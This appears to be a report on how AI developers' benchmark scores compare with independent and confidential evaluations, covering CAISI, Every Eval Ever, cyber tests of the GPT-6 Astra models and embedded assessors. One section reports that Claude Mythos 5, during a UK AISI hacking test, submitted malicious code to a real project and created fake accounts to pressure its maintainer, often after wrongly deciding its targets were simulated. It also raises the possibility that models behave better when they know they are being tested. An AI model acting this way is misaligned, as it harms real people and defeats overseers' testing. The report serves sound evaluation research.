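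With 500 tasks, the seven-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and a paired comparison would give a smaller error, so the gap is probably real. The five extra points that V4 lost compared with Opus are less certain. They could be partly chance, or V4 could depend more on DeepSeek's scaffold. CAISI could test this by running V4 in that scaffold with the same token budget.

Kimi K2 Thinking's 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to establish. Moonshot lists its score as "with tools", and CAISI refers readers to an earlier evaluation for its method. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a temperature of 1.0 and a context length of 256,000 tokens for nearly all its benchmarks, and a limit of 96,000 reasoning tokens for GPQA. It also warns that the chat mode on Moonshot's website may not reproduce the published scores, because it offers fewer tools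 and allows fewer steps. The gap therefore shows how much scores can differ between two set-ups, and is poor evidence about Moonshot's honesty.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, CAISI's score for Moonshot's model is almost five points higher than Moonshot's own. CAISI's score for GPT-5 is also higher than the one in Moonshot's table, 89.8% against 87.1%, so the two testers probably prompted the models or graded the answers differently. Moonshot is unlikely to have been trying to exaggerate, since it published the lower score for its own model.

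A developer's score and an independent score can seem to conflict when they come from different benchmarks with similar names. CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking at 84.3% on OTIS-AIME 2025, while Moonshot reported 99.1% on AIME25. OTIS-AIME 2025 is a mock version of the AIME competition, and Moonshot let the model run Python code on AIME25.

### Accurate scores on favorable benchmarks

A developer can report every score accurately and still give a misleading impression of how its model compares with others. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's V4 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report. On CAISI's own suite, V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

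CAISI's results depend heavily on the type of benchmark. V4 scored 74% on the science questions of FrontierScience, against 72% for Opus 4.6, and was also slightly ahead on three sets of math problems. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 46% to 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, and by 44% to 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

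This pattern could come from contamination of the public benchmarks or from a real weakness in the abilities that the private tests measure, since those tests also differ in content from the public ones. CAISI combined all the results on a scale where a 200-point increase means three times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus scored 999.

CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks before seeing results. That would rule out choosing benchmarks afterward to make DeepSeek V4 look worse, but the suite could still happen to favor American models, and CAISI's mandate includes pursuing American dominance in standards. DeepSeek can't check the PortBench result because it doesn't have the tasks.

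In July 2026, CAISI examined a claim by another Chinese developer, Z.ai, that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding. But on CAISI's own uncontaminated programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. CAISI did not dispute any scores, but its test did not support Z.ai's ranking of GLM-5.2 against the Claude models.

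### Every Eval Ever: a common record of results

Collecting pairs of developer-reported and independent scores by hand is slow because each source uses its own format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database meant to solve this problem. It reports that in early May the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 formats. Converters import results from common harnesses such as HELM and Inspect, and volunteers add others from papers and leaderboards.

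Each record covers one run of a test. One field shows whether the developer, an independent party or the record's contributor ran it. Another shows whether the result was copied from a document or came directly from a test run. Other fields give the harness and its version, the hosting company or inference engine, the temperature and other settings, the meaning of the metric, and the uncertainty. An optional second file stores the prompt, answer and score for every item.

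If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out and the record shows that it is missing. The database keeps conflicting results, so it has both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with the name of its harness. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, but they can add a corrected one that points to the original.

Many fields are empty, as these averages over the 31 formats show:

| Information | Share of records that include it |
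|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |

The table gives each format equal weight, which makes the largest sources look better than they are. When every run is counted equally, the platform is missing or unknown for about 99% of them. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers tend to leave out such details.

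### What the database reveals about harnesses

Batzner and colleagues used the records to trace several differences that the scores alone would not explain. One concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It is calculated as

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of units)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. For Llama 2 7B on the same text, with the same total loss, perplexity is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who compared these two numbers from papers without checking the units would conclude that one copy of the model was much worse.

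They also reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three small open models and compared the results with Stanford's published records item by item. Items could be matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three involved Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same thing. Both runs had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but no question was the same. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different products.

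On another benchmark, the questions were correct but the official run recorded blank answers. The model, Pythia, had started every reply with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the end of the reply. The official run therefore scored every answer zero, while the local run, which used different hosting software, kept the text and gave some credit. If a developer had published the higher score for its own model, it might have looked exaggerated.

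Changing the scaffold produced larger gaps than any CAISI reported. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent, so switching scaffolds reversed the two models' ranking.

### The cost of running everything again

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the whole collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 230,000 runs of 1,000 items each, with about 100 tokens per question and 20 per answer. The lowest estimate is for a very cheap model, with no grading model. With a mid-priced model and 60% more tokens for grading, the cost is $221,000, and with an expensive model it is $368,000.

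They call this a vast underestimate because it excludes agents, long reasoning, failed attempts and human graders. Twenty tokens is a reasonable length for "The answer is B", but current models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning first. If each answer took 10,000 tokens at the expensive model's price of $25 per million, a run would cost $250 in output alone, and the whole collection would cost almost $58 million.

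Checking a single claim costs far less. The CORE-Bench Hard runs cost between $68 and $412 each. Cost is therefore only one reason that independent checks are scarce. Others include missing settings and the lack of any obligation to check.

### How few results have a second reporter

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analyzed about 102,000 results from Every Eval Ever. The results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% of which had only one reporter. Scores from different reporters can be compared only for the remaining combinations, roughly 900.

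Most of the results also lack the details needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues checked for the temperature and maximum reply length and, for agents, the harness and the test's plan and limits. At least one of these was missing from 96.5% of the results. For 180 combinations with both a developer's report and an independent one, the developers' reports had an average of 0.0% of the basic settings filled in, and the independent reports 16.6%. Some developers, such as Moonshot, publish settings in footnotes, so the developers' figure partly reflects what the database collected.

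Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which more than one organization had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. They also give a rate of only 7.2% among all combinations with several reporters, but the two rates count different units. Neither rate accounts for random variation, and some of the differences are between two independent testers, so the results do not mean that half of developers' scores are unreliable.

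The disagreement rate has also changed as the collection has grown. By November 2026, the project's live website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, listed 134,652 results and a rate of 21%. The share with a missing setting had fallen to 78%. Only 8% of the results came from developers.

In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) collected 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with no clear difference between American and Chinese companies. Only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough pairs to be useful.

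This is the broadest estimate of developers' bias, but it is not solid. The language model that matched the names and settings may have made systematic mistakes, and some pairs of scores that looked comparable came from different set-ups. An internal audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning models. SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains the method, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, which contradicts the estimate of 5.0 points.

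### How selection distorts the comparisons

Developers choose which results to publish, so their reported scores can be slightly higher than independent ones even when every score was measured honestly. Suppose a company's model is exactly as good as its rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance moves each measured lead by about two points. If the company publishes the ten results with the largest leads, its model will appear to be about 1.5 points ahead on average. An outsider who reruns the same ten will find an average lead of about zero, because the published leads were due to chance.

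Preregistration would limit selective reporting, because readers could see which planned tests a company had not reported. Reuel and colleagues found no results in their collection that linked to a preregistration.

Independent evaluators also choose which models and tests to cover. They test famous models. Excluding human baselines, five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often in Every Eval Ever. Evaluators also prefer tests that are cheap to run, which helps explain their attention to GPQA, and sometimes tests that developers don't report. For example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran only tests of hacking ability on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and gave no developer scores for comparison.

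It is unclear whether the resulting bias makes gaps look more or less common than they are. Journalists wrote about the 15-point gap between o3's reported and independent scores, and they rarely write about a developer's score that an outsider confirms to within one point, which makes gaps look more common. But testers look harder for mistakes when their score differs from the developer's, which makes agreement look more common. A fair estimate would require testing a random sample of developers' claims and publishing every first result, which nobody seems to have done.

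### Agreement by type of test

This count covers the individual pairs with identifiable sources and uses a three-point gap as the dividing line. It leaves out the endorsed Mistral score and includes each developer's score only once.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Within three points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 11 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 0 |
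| FrontierMath | 1 | 0 |

Moonshot reported a score of 23.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, and Artificial Analysis measured 22.3%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

For multiple-choice science questions, a developer's score is usually within three points of an independent one. The 11 GPQA pairs aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. There are too few pairs to give a rate for other knowledge tests, and the MMLU-Pro result suggests that scores may not agree as closely on all of them as on GPQA.

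Agreement within three points is also too loose to rank the best models, so customers can't choose between them by comparing companies' announcements. On Artificial Analysis' GPQA leaderboard, two settings of GPT-6 Astra score 96.3% and 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. Each question is worth half a point, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by two questions.

For agents, the public pairs of developer and independent scores don't support an estimate of how often the two agree. CAISI's two comparisons on SWE-bench Verified both show gaps of more than five points, and changing the scaffold can move a score by 35 points. A developer's agent score is best treated as the result for that particular scaffold and budget until someone repeats it with the same ones. Independent checks are especially scarce for agents. In Reuel and colleagues' data, developers were the only source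 for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Most public safety results come from outsiders alone, so there is usually no developer's score to compare them with. The low figure for safety benchmarks therefore does not mean that outsiders have confirmed developers' safety scores. Developers and institutes do test the same models for dangerous abilities, but mostly under confidential agreements before release.

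## Confidential tests before release

Few public test items exist for the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a weapon, partly because a good item can also teach the ability it tests. Developers instead let chosen outsiders test their models under agreements, often before release. In-house and outside results for the same model have rarely come from the same test, so it is easier to compare the decisions based on them than the scores.

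### The first exchanges, 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published tests of two models that they had received before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute gave both models the 40 public hacking tasks of Cybench. Claude solved 13 and o1 solved 18, while the best older model run for comparison solved 14. The UK institute used its own set of tasks, many of them private.

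The o1 model solved every task that the best older model had solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, the same model would solve all four of the tasks on which they differed about one time in eight, so this was weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking.

The institutes compared each new model with other models. They did not compare their results with the developers' in-house figures, and the two institutes' hacking scores came from different tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports how closely a developer and an institute agree. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale.

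In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI ran its in-house safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models were already public, though each company relaxed some safeguards for the other. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

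Each company used its own tests, so differences between the testers are mixed up with differences between the tests. To separate them, both companies would have to run both sets of tests on both companies' models. Neither company published an in-house replication, such as Anthropic running OpenAI's accuracy test on Claude and also finding that it declined up to 70% of the questions.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

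OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, rates models' hacking skills. A model qualifies as "Critical", a higher rating than "High", if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

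UK AISI tested the model, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

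A second outside tester, Irregular, scored GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on shorter tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Zero Energy: successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy: median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Zero Energy: median cost | – | $429 | $168 |
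| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | – |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | – |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% | – |

UK AISI said its results support OpenAI's view of both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also fit its lower rating. OpenAI and UK AISI therefore agree about all three models, although they published no score on a common test.

However, OpenAI's first statement was easy to agree with because OpenAI said only that Critical was possible. A failed break-in at the institute would not have contradicted that, since the model might have succeeded with better prompts or more time. The institute's successes provide some direct evidence for a rating that had been a precaution. But they mainly concern the second route to Critical, an attack on a hardened target, while the first route requires successes against many real systems. The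 comparison was also not blind, since OpenAI had announced its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published.

Zero Energy is also statistically a single item. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate on this network at 78% or more, with 95% confidence, but provides very little evidence about its performance on other networks. The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, some of which might have ended in failure.

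Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. In Irregular's last row, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, so a test with active defenders might show a much smaller gap between the two models than Zero Energy did.

Irregular also reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the rating. It judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are central to OpenAI's definition. Irregular's targets may have been harder than Zero Energy, or the setup error may explain the difference. Time may also have been a factor, since the model typically needed almost two days to complete Zero Energy and would usually have failed a test that stopped after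 one. Running both testers' targets with the same time limit would help to identify the cause.

Such comparisons usually have few runs, as the institute's earlier tests show. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If OpenAI had run the same test and the model had succeeded five times out of ten, nobody could have told whether the two laboratories' results differed by more than chance.

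UK AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what the models can do, not what a customer can make them do. On the second question, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of attempts to get around the model's rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking this would require an outside score on the same requests, and the Zero Energy results can't substitute for one.

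### Two analyses of the same test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge that was supposed to stay inside a simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and not told them to avoid using it. The institute ran the challenge 122 times and disclosed in its first account that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted.

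On October 23 the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses that agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run out of 79 for all the other models combined. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both analyses also found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models tested.

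Neither Anthropic nor the institute treats the model's apparent belief that it was in a simulation as an excuse. Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated it for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. They advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

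The two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum gives two possible explanations, improved training or the models' awareness that someone was testing them. The evidence supports either explanation, because newer Claude models attacked less and also said more often that they were in a test.

If awareness is the explanation, it affects far more than this incident. A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use could get identical, overly favorable scores from a developer and an institute that run the same test separately, so comparing results between laboratories would not reveal the problem.

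Two organizations reading the same transcripts can correct each other's misreadings, but finding out how often the behavior would recur requires running the models again. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in simulated copies of the original test, and Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated. However, the same institute ran both tests and built the simulated environment for the second.

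Anthropic's analysis, which UK AISI (2026) calls independent, was independent of the institute but examined the conduct of Anthropic's own model. Its harsh verdict is therefore more convincing than a mild one would have been. Anthropic's view of the newer models deserves more caution, because a developer has a commercial interest in showing that its training has improved.

### A figure just below two

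Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 led to another comparison of in-house and outside judgments, this time with numbers. Among other subjects, the report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems build their successors ever faster, safety work may not keep pace, so the company has set an early warning threshold for this risk.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report described the speedup as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly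 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. The company and its reviewer had almost the same number but disagreed about what it meant for the threshold, and a reader who saw only their conclusion about overall risk would have missed this.

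METR then made its own, broader estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

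The choice of analysis changed the estimate at least as much as random error did, so two careful teams could easily get estimates on opposite sides of a threshold of two, even with the same data.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR could do this work because Anthropic gave its staff access. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the study of research speed, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

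Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and share reasoned conclusions. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

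*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, redact the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

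Redactions can also be harmless. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the public report left out parts of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato, of METR, wrote that these omissions had not affected the conclusions or the tone. Readers can't tell a minor redaction from a major one without such a statement, so assessors need the right to make it. METR did more when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

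In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Even a short delay can leave customers and other governments to form their first judgment from OpenAI's account alone, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI finished testing the model on November 13 but did not publish until December 1, when it had been on sale for about two weeks.

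An assessor who reviews in-house results without rerunning the tests has not replicated them, but can still change the company's decision. In the earlier example, a company promised extra security for any model that completed at least half of 200 simulated break-ins, and its staff counted 98 successes. If an embedded assessor read all 200 transcripts and found four successes that the grader had wrongly marked as failures, the corrected score would be 51%, and the company would have to add the security.

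But if the staff had used a poor prompt or a weak scaffold, the transcripts would accurately record a model performing below its best, and regrading them would still give too low a score. An experienced assessor might suspect this from the way the model gets stuck, but measuring the effect requires running the break-ins again with a different set-up.

METR's study of research speed was mostly a reanalysis. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mainly to analyze data, and based its benchmark estimate on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports also relied heavily on what the company provided. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, it drew on passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and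 answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has also independently measured several Claude models on its own software tasks, but those results can't confirm a score on Anthropic's tests because the tasks are different.

Embedded assessors are still well placed to replicate in-house tests because they can use the exact unreleased model and read the full protocol, which outsiders usually can't. It would help if these agreements also gave assessors the right to choose a few in-house tests at random, rerun them with their own software, and publish both scores, even if the items stay secret. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

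### Classified tests in the United States

The US government's testing of AI models has become more secretive. A June 2026 order set up classified benchmarks. CAISI has reportedly been told to stop publishing reports on individual models, which had included its tests of Chinese models. In August the government finalized voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities but withheld the framework that describes them.

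NIST kept publishing testing methods after the June order, releasing drafts on designing custom assessments and on measuring uplift. Outsiders can therefore read the government's advice on how to specify a test, report uncertainty and check a grader, but they can't find out whether the classified tests follow it.

A company could announce that the government's confidential tests agreed with its own. Unless readers knew the number of items, the tolerance and the settings, they couldn't tell whether the two scores were a point apart or only fell on the same side of a distant threshold.

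### The European Commission's right to test

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can now test a model without the developer's invitation. Article 92 allows an evaluation when the developer has provided insufficient information or when the Commission needs to investigate risks at the level of the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

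A developer that dislikes the American or British institute's methods can generally decline the next test. The Commission, however, could require access to the same version that the developer tested, and could also ask for the developer's protocol and logs. With all of this, which a second laboratory seldom gets, it could rerun the test and compare the results item by item.

However, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are weakest in the period when UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its scores, and the Act protects trade secrets, so a compulsory test can be as hard for outside scientists to check as a voluntary one.

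### The case for secrecy and its cost

The security argument is strongest for the test items. A realistic task about making a pathogen more dangerous, with a detailed answer key, is partly a set of instructions. Publishing a hacking task may expose flaws in software that people still use. Contamination is another reason to keep items hidden, because a government can't rebuild its tests every year for new models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models to try it solved it.

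Results can be sensitive too. Attackers can use a ranking of models by their usefulness in an attack to choose which one to steal or misuse. Developers may also share more with a tester who promises to keep it confidential, especially about weaknesses they haven't fixed.

Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a confidential test. An outsider could audit SWE-Bench Pro, and the institutes could correct Singapore's first GSM8K score, only because they could see the tasks, code or logs. A classified test could have equally serious faults, and the people relying on it would be less likely to notice them. If only one laboratory may run the test, nobody can measure its reproducibility.

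Testers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the items secret while still publishing much about the test. UK AISI released the number of successful runs on Zero Energy, the times and costs, the state of the safeguards, and its own setup error. Those details are enough for readers to calculate an interval and debate whether the result supports the Critical rating.

A government could also have a second laboratory with security clearance run its classified tests without seeing the first results, then publish the gap between the scores. Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the item file so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the questions. It could also run a public reference suite on the same model, with the same host and software, and publish the score. A public score far below the reference result would suggest, before anyone acted on the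 classified score, that the model was running badly, perhaps with its replies cut short.

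## Use of public test methods inside AI companies

AI companies run public tests on unreleased models, though often not exactly as published. The best records of this are *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. For many tests, it gives the items, the grader and the organization that ran the test.

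### Software that anyone can install

UK AISI's Inspect separates the parts of a test, so a company can connect an unreleased model without changing the rest. Each test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and tests of agents also need a sandbox. In one UK AISI example, a hacking exercise, an agent explores a closed-off system to find a hidden string, the "flag". About a dozen lines of code specify the file of challenges, the agent's instructions and two tools, the sandbox, and a scorer that looks for the flag in the answer. One setting gives the agent three attempts, and a company that changed it to one would probably get a lower score on what looked like the same test.

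Inspect saves a log of each run, and UK AISI provides commands for reading logs, converting them to other formats, and scoring them again. A company can therefore run a secret model on its own computers and send the log to an outsider, who can regrade the answers without access to the model.

Anyone using a log needs to know which version of the software produced it. One set of UK AISI release notes lists a fix for long Gemini replies that had been stopping at an output limit. Two laboratories could get different Gemini scores if only one had installed the fix. Another change stops the regrading command from loading a file just because a log names it as the scorer, which is a sensible precaution when logs come from other organizations.

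EleutherAI's harness is older and best suited to fixed sets of questions. It can compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. A developer can see these probabilities for its own model even if customers can't. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming and is intended partly for companies that build applications on other companies' models.

The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect. Its release notes show that Inspect works with Claude and Gemini, but not whether Anthropic or Google uses it in-house. Where Anthropic names the software it uses to run its general capability tests, it lists its product Claude Code, the public mini-swe-agent and several internal harnesses, but not Inspect. The evidence that developers use public questions is stronger than the evidence that they use public software.

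### One public test inside Anthropic

Toolathlon tests whether an agent can do office work. It has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Programs check the files and records the agent leaves behind. Anthropic ran it in-house on Fable 5.1, with three trials per task.

Anthropic chose to test the version of Fable 5.1 that customers use, which hands the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. This happened in 11 of the 324 trials, and safety filters ended four more, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1's score of 77.8% therefore includes some work by Opus 4.8. If the four stopped trials had succeeded, the score would have been 79.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6%, but without the filters, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

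Anthropic then kept the versions constant by using the final release of June 2026 and freezing the software containers. Some tasks rely on live financial data, which changes daily, so Anthropic recorded the data and reused the recording. It left a few known faults in the checking programs because the faults affect every model in the same way.

To check its set-up, Anthropic used the authors' published records of eight models at work. It replayed these records and found that its tasks, prompts and checkers matched the originals exactly. A replay doesn't test the software that queries the model, so Anthropic also compared its scores for two older models with the public leaderboard. The last column recalculates the leaderboard's scores without runs that produced no record at all:

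| Model | Anthropic | Leaderboard | Leaderboard without empty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 76.2% | 78.9% |

The authors' harness had produced 8 empty runs for Sonnet and 11 for Opus, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Excluding them removes more than half of each gap, leaving 1.3 and 1.0 points. Both are smaller than the roughly two points by which two such tests typically differ by chance, judging by how often the models passed a task in some trials and failed it in others. But three trials per task are too few to show that the scores match within four points, because the 90% intervals for both gaps extend slightly further.

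The last step would be to publish the logs. In its card, Anthropic reports the average score, the share of tasks passed at least once, the share passed every time, and the average length of a run. To regrade the results, an outsider would need a record of every run, like those the test's developers published.

### Counting the tests in system cards

Anthropic describes 29 tests in its capabilities chapter, not counting those in the life sciences. Different versions or subsets of a test, such as OfficeQA and OfficeQA Pro, count as one. The count rests on the assumption that Anthropic ran any test for which it names no outside tester.

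| Who ran the test | Software | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside organization | That organization's | 6 | CursorBench, ARC-AGI |
| Anthropic | The publisher's set-up, or one the publisher also uses | 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own version | 5 | Toolathlon, Legal Agent Benchmark |
| Anthropic | Not named | 13 | Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench |

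Most of the 23 in-house tests use questions that anyone can obtain, but for more than half of them another laboratory wouldn't know which software to install.

Anthropic also disclosed changes to at least seven of the in-house tests. It had experts correct 31 of the 71 physics problems in CritPt. It dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program, because the original program failed too many of the checks. Such repairs improve a test but make the results harder to compare with anyone else's, unless the publisher adopts them. Anthropic found that the prompt in BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, mixed up all four camera positions. The public version now has this correction and another from Anthropic.

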